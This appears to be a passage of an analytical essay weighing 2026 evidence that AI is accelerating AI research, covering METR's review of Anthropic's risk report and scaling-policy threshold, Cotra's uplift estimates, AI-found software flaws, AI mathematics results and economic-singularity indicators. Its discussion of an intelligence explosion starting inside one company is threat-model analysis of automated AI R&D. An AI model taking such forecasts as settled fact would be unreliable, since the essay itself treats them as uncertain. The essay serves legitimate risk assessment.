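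Anthropic's statements give some reason to agree with him. In April 2026 the company said that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. Greenblatt has suggested that, with compute unchanged, the speed-up in research is roughly the uplift raised to the power 0.55. By that formula, a true fourfold uplift would speed up research 2.1-fold. Either the staff overestimated their gains, as the developers in METR's trial did, or people's speed affects research less than the formula implies.

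METR had already criticized Anthropic for relying on such surveys. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, citing a staff survey as part of the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found the survey's sample too small, its questions too coarse and their framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument covered only full automation, even though AI could speed up research a great deal before it replaced anyone.

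METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, because its own tests and several weeks of public use had shown no sign that the model could automate a whole field. It would probably have disagreed based on the published evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended heavily on evidence the public couldn't see. The criticism of the staff survey, which suggested that AI helped only a little in February, applies equally to the emoji poll, which suggested that it helped twelvefold in October.

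### The August report and the company's own threshold

In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa writes that it gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the indicators in the private report.

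"Less than two" is technically true of 1.97, but most readers would take it to mean something lower. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

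The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling risks as its models improve. It is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra (2026) argues from METR's report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already met it.

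She may be right, but a doubling in METR's sense doesn't quite settle the question. METR compared the current pace with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a slow stretch. If Anthropic progressed faster during some sustained earlier period, the policy would require twice that faster rate.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She also estimates that if AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must be making each researcher much more than twice as fast, perhaps ten times as fast.

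Cotra's argument starts from effective compute, which grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Only algorithmic progress has sped up. If training compute and algorithms each normally contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the pace requires four units. Training compute still contributes one, so algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms normally account for two-thirds of progress, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra widens her range to between two and three times because nobody is sure how large the speed-up is or how much of it comes from AI.

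Next, Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and that this compute hasn't grown faster than before. The rate at which algorithms improve then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour and doubling it takes four times.

These two steps combine into a formula:

uplift = (1 + (a − 1)/s)^(1/w)

Here a is the speed-up in overall progress that AI causes, s is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, and w is the weight of labour in research. The table starts with a = 2, s = 0.5 and w = 0.5, then changes one assumption at a time.

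| Assumption changed | Researcher uplift needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9-fold |
| AI speeds up progress 1.3-fold | 2.6-fold |
| AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold | 5.8-fold |
| AI speeds up progress 3-fold | 25-fold |
| Algorithms supply two-thirds of progress | 6.3-fold |
| Labour has a weight of 0.7 | 4.8-fold |
| Labour has a weight of 0.3 | 39-fold |

The answer therefore depends mostly on the size of the speed-up and the weight of labour. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3-fold or threefold, and varying only the speed-up across that range moves the answer from under three to 25. The weight of labour is a simplifying assumption that economists have not managed to measure well. The share of progress from algorithms matters less, at least within the range Cotra considers.

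Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. She therefore raises her estimate of the uplift from between four and nine to about ten. From a starting estimate of 6.3, that increase would mean that a given amount of research effort now improves algorithms about a fifth more slowly than it would have without the acceleration. That is plausible, but it is a judgement, and Cotra says the true uplift could be substantially higher or lower.

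A tenfold uplift in this sense means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day. That is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

Cotra notes that her result matches the twelvefold gain that staff reported. The match is weak support because the polls are so unreliable and her range is so wide. Kwa guesses that an uplift of about 3.5 would be enough to double the overall pace. He applies Greenblatt's formula to the whole speed-up, without Cotra's separate steps for training compute and harder ideas.

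The estimate would also be lower if Anthropic's researchers have more compute for experiments than the old trend would have given them, which the public can't check. With equal weights, labour and experiment compute multiply together, so 1.5 times as much compute as the trend would reduce the ninefold uplift in the table to sixfold.

### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra then concludes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

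Some invented numbers show how such a short date can arise. Suppose Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in one year, and every further block of that size doubles the pace. Progress is then hyperbolic, and any number of further blocks fit into the next 12 months. If each block raises the pace by half instead, they fit into two years. If each raises it by a tenth, they fit into ten years.

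The date depends on how much each advance speeds up the next, and METR's estimate of a single doubling doesn't show that. The first part of the rise probably also had other causes, and a company can't repeat a one-off gain. The feedback would be strong if AI's help had grown from very little to its present level within a few months, but weaker if it had been growing gradually since 2024 and the old trend already included some of it.

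There are good reasons to take the extrapolation seriously. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of compute or data, and found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also removed the details of that analysis. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make important contributions to training new models on its own. METR says AI can't yet do this.

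People who followed the subject closely had also expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for 2026. Many readers had thought the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario extreme, but Lifland and colleagues write that, by the project's calculations, the speed-up from AI is now about five months ahead of it. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold six weeks earlier. He thinks others should have believed what the companies were telling them.

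METR's findings also bear on the dispute about whether a shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion. If labour were a very poor substitute for experiments, even unlimited AI labour might only double the research effort. Cotra's first step implies that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before. If AI labour caused that speed-up while experiments stayed on their old trend, the strictest versions of the bottleneck argument are wrong. But the evidence for both conditions is redacted, and a looser limit could still apply a few steps later.

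In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, because AI is already helping more and improving faster than he expected. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that, because continued acceleration also depends on whether the feedback is strong enough with a fixed amount of compute.

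Superintelligence also requires more than rising scores on tasks that a computer can grade, which are the only tasks METR's estimate covers. AI is still much worse at judging what to research than at programming. Cotra's date is better treated as a serious possibility than as a central forecast. If a second measurement showed Anthropic progressing at three or four times its old rate by the summer of 2027, without unusual growth in compute, the case for compounding would be much stronger. If the rate were still close to twice the old one, that would suggest that AI had made research faster without starting a runaway.

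### How far Anthropic represents the field

Anthropic isn't representative of the AI industry. It specializes in programming, the work AI speeds up most, and its staff use models that other companies can't buy. It may also have been catching up after its slow period. The 1.4-fold estimate, which includes all developers, is therefore a better starting point for the whole field than the 1.9-fold estimate, although it combines companies that may be progressing at quite different rates.

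METR's time horizons are a partial check. The ECI rises in a roughly straight line when time horizons grow exponentially, so if the ECI's slope nearly doubled across the field, the time horizon's doubling time should have nearly halved. METR's November figure of 3.6 months for the best models shows no such change. But METR had altered its tasks, and the models it tested may be well behind those Anthropic uses internally.

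Evidence from one company is enough to show that a speed-up of this kind is possible, and the leader's pace may matter more than the average if an intelligence explosion could begin in a single company. But that evidence can't show whether other companies will follow. Competitors with similar models and more compute might speed up just as much. They might already have done so unnoticed, since METR has published no comparable assessment of the pace at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Sam Altman said in September that he supported giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. Assessing OpenAI with the same measures and baseline would show more about the field than another estimate from Anthropic's data.

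## Discoveries, revenue and economic growth

If AI progress has sped up, the world should eventually produce more because of it. The evidence is mixed. Programmers are finding security flaws several times as fast as in 2025, and AI solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics during the autumn of 2026. AI companies' revenue is also growing faster, but the economy as a whole was growing at about its usual rate in mid-2026.

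### Looking for a bend in the record

For *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected all the public records of discoveries they could find. They looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when they thought AI's effects might start to show. They counted any advance in public knowledge, including a faster version of a known algorithm, whether or not anyone had credited AI. This total includes the work of people who used AI without mentioning it, but it can't show what caused a change.

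The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The fourth column of the table compares the yearly rate so far in 2026 with the total for 2025.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Change in rate | Credited to AI in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8-fold | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11-fold | 46% |
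| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8-fold | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5-fold | 1.3% |

The low shares for Firefox and Microsoft probably understate AI's role, since Microsoft told customers in July to expect more fixes because AI was helping defenders find flaws.

The share of cURL's flaws rated "low" severity fell from 7 of 9 to 22 of 36, so trivial flaws don't explain the rise there. But the flaws credited to AI were more often minor than the others. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of reported flaws rose 45%. Attackers sometimes take years to exploit a flaw, so the gap may narrow.

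Cunningham and Rush found no clear change in the pace of improvement across seven records of algorithmic efficiency. One of the best records is for the chess program Stockfish, because a tester plays every new version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine. Since 2013 Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength, with no sign of acceleration. Its developers have credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

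AI has contributed more to the nanoGPT contest, in which people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Cunningham and Shetty report that 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in less than two years. One human invention, a training method called Muon, saved 21%, while two of the AI contributions saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. Progress picked up in September 2025 after eight slow months, and some contestants may have used AI without saying so.

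Some of the other records were unlikely to show a change by August. Gurobi sells software for integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, as in assigning crews to flights. The company releases one major version a year, and those from 2022 to 2025 brought speed gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%. Progress is even slower on matrix multiplication, which mathematicians measure by an exponent that describes how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger. Six improvements since 2010 have lowered the best proven exponent by only 0.0024 in total, and it is normal for eight months to pass without a new record.

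### Why flaws and not algorithms?

METR offers four possible explanations for the difference. People may have spent more on AI in some fields, some problems may suit AI better, companies may keep some discoveries secret, and some records may be too poor to show a change.

Spending probably explains part of the rise in vulnerabilities found. In April, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing them. Spending is a poor explanation for the results of the nanoGPT contest, since the researcher Jerry Tworek has remarked that people had put a lot of AI work into it for little result. Stockfish has some of the best records, so poor records can't explain its results.

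The other two explanations are more convincing. A large program contains many flaws that nobody has looked for, and an AI can often test whether an attack works. Stockfish's developers have spent more than a decade searching for improvements, so the easy ones are mostly gone. Secrecy matters most for AI training algorithms, because a company that finds a better one has good reason not to publish it. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled fits this explanation.

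The flat records are therefore modest evidence against a general acceleration in algorithms, and weaker evidence about what AI companies have achieved privately.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

In August, Cunningham and Rush thought an acceleration in mathematics was likely but hard to measure. By then AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists. One was the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, to which AI helped find a counterexample in three or more dimensions. People had solved 13 of the 100 problems on mathematician Ben Green's list from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. Three more were solved in the first months of 2026, one of them only in part. If solutions came at random at the old rate, more than a quarter of years would have three or more.

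The number of papers is a poor measure of discovery. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the main preprint server nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but AI also makes it easier to write papers that contain little that is new.

The evidence became much stronger in the autumn. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the problem as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

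On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech et al. estimate very roughly that this much computing costs between $100 and $1,000.

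On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in the language Lean. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checking programs accept the proof.

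### One proof and a rate of proofs

A single correct proof is enough to show that AI can help solve a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve since 1859. It is much weaker evidence about the rate of discovery, which can only be assessed with a consistent count of discoveries, a baseline from earlier years and some measure of effort.

The human effort behind these results varied greatly. Alpöge guided Claude for months, according to Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, while most of OpenAI's October results needed only one prompt. But OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, producing results on about 9% of them and full solutions to about 6%. Mathematicians have never seriously attempted thousands of open problems within a few months, so some of the jump reflects the number of attempts. OpenAI had earlier reported a success rate of 45%, which shows how much the rate can depend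 on the choice of problems.

A new AI model may also clear a backlog of problems that took decades to build up. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, running the same AI again produces less than the first run because it has already picked the apples within its reach. If the same is true of open problems, the 372 results show how far one AI model can reach, and the future rate of results depends on how much further each new one can reach.

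Counting discoveries can mislead even when every proof is correct. One of OpenAI's October results was that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Nobody had ruled out zeros in a strip of fixed width before, and the mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined doing so without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Six weeks later, Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis made the result redundant, because under the hypothesis all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. A list of discoveries would still count both results, although the second implies the first.

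*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the rate of progress. It ranks open mathematical problems by importance. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno \| Phil \| oSoph, 2026) gives some of the figures. Of the top 300 problems, 95 were resolved in 2026, 88 of them by AI or by people working with it. The last six months brought about 25 years of progress at the earlier pace, which would be a fiftyfold acceleration. However, this compares a burst of a few months with an average over decades, and it can't show whether the next 88 problems will take AI six months or ten years.

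Mathematics has clearly sped up in 2026, by a large but uncertain amount, but it is unusually well suited to AI. The mathematician Tao (2026) explains in *Math 2.0* that anyone can check a proof objectively, that finding one requires no experiments, and that most of the literature is available digitally. AI companies gave mathematics priority for these reasons. Tao adds that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after enormous spending on computing.

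The October results have little economic value so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of them, though he expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them.

### What customers pay for AI

Todd prefers revenue to benchmarks because revenue is harder to manipulate. Companies can train a model to do well on a test, but customers stop paying if the model isn't useful. He calculated in spring 2026 that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026.

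This apparent acceleration could occur even if no company were growing faster than before. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. Suppose one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 10 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a growing share of the total.

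Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in three months in early 2026, a yearly rate of 81-fold. Todd thought it couldn't sustain that rate because there weren't enough chips. His figures end when Anthropic had just caught up with OpenAI, so they don't show whether it could keep growing 10-fold a year without taking customers from competitors. Revenue can also rise because more people start using abilities AI already has, so faster revenue growth doesn't by itself show that AI is improving faster.

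Todd also watches the price of computing. If an AI could replace an office worker who earns $50 an hour, companies would bid up the price of the chips it runs on. In spring 2026 a widely used AI chip rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so each worker cost about 20 cents an hour. The low price suggests these AIs were still far from replacing whole workers. But after falling about 30% a year for a long time, chip rental prices had risen 30% in four months. Stronger demand for AI or a temporary shortage of chips could explain the rise.

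AI companies are still small compared with the economy. By their own figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025, roughly a thousandth of American output. Even eight times that revenue would be less than 1% of output. Revenue can understate what customers gain, but normal economic fluctuations could easily hide a rise this small.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

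In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asks whether improvements in information technology could make the growth of the whole economy keep accelerating, and proposes a way to recognize such a singularity before it arrives. The answer depends on how easily computers and software can replace labour, much as the effect of a compute shortage depends on how easily AI labour can replace experiments.

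If machines replace labour poorly, growth slows to the rate that labour allows. If they replace it well enough, an ever larger share of production comes from machines that help to produce more machines. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years, assuming that the workforce stays the same size, capital becomes 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25.

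Nordhaus proposed six tests for the singularity and concluded that it was not near, as he had in a 2015 draft. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since rerun three of the tests and added other indicators. Its *Tracking the economic singularity* gives the results as of 1 July 2026.

| What the test looks for | Nordhaus, with data to about 2014 | Stanford, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital replaces labour easily | Unclear | Not tested |
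| Productivity growth rises | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output, at an increasing rate | No | Left out |
| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures miss more and more productivity growth | No | Not yet tested |

Nordhaus used the tests with positive results to estimate a date. He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which occurred in his simulation when capital's share of income reached about 80%. The actual share was about 40% and rising by almost half a percentage point a year, so it would reach 80% around 2100. This is a weak basis for a date because it assumes the share will keep rising at the same rate, while growth accelerates in his own model.

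The Stanford researchers dropped the fourth test because a singularity could either raise or lower the ratio of capital to output. Companies might build huge numbers of data centres before AI raised output much, which would increase the ratio. Later, each machine might produce so much more that the ratio fell.

Six of Stanford's 12 indicators are neutral, four give mild evidence and two give strong evidence. The lab compares each indicator's average over the past year with simulations based on its behaviour before 2020. An average higher than 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one higher than 95% counts as strong. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, two or three of the 12 would pass the 80% mark by chance.

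The two strong results, for the share of income that goes to capital and the share of business assets made up of software and research, are less impressive than their label suggests. In the simulations, each indicator's trend stops in 2010, so an indicator that has only kept rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. Both shares were already rising long before modern AI.

The more direct signs are all neutral. Output, output per hour of work and total factor productivity, which measures growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, were all growing at about their usual rates, and electricity generation was growing slightly faster than usual. So no economic singularity was under way in the United States by the middle of 2026, but these figures are too early to show any effect of the autumn's advances.

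### Slow adoption and fast research

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect such ordinary statistics even if AI models were improving very quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing better AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organizations to use those products well. The last stage is usually the slowest. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. A hospital that adopts AI likewise has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

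The evidence from 2026 mostly fits this view. Todd estimates that AI could do an hour-long programming task for about 30 cents, compared with $30 for a person, yet national productivity hadn't visibly changed. Mathematicians will need years to understand proofs that AI produced in hours or months. But productivity would also look unchanged if AI weren't yet very useful, so the figures don't show that slow adoption is the reason. The rapid growth in revenue suggests that adoption can be quick where a tool is easy to try and its results are easy to check, as in programming.

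The strongest reply is that an intelligence explosion would need very little adoption outside AI companies. A company can give a new model to its own researchers before anyone else has it, without approval from regulators or customers. If the model helps them build a better one, they can use that one to build the next. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that part of this feedback loop already works, while the wider economy looks much the same as before.

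Adoption still matters to this process because companies need customers, or investors who expect customers, to pay for the next generation of chips. A company with enough chips and cash could keep improving its software for a while without new customers, but it couldn't keep multiplying its computing power indefinitely.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many abilities improve only through use in the real world, where developers discover mistakes that no test revealed. An AI that became very good at designing algorithms might still need years of experience in hospitals or on building sites. If they are right, AI research could accelerate for some time before productivity did. National statistics would then be a good way to detect an economic singularity, but they would give only a late and unreliable warning of an intelligence explosion inside a company.
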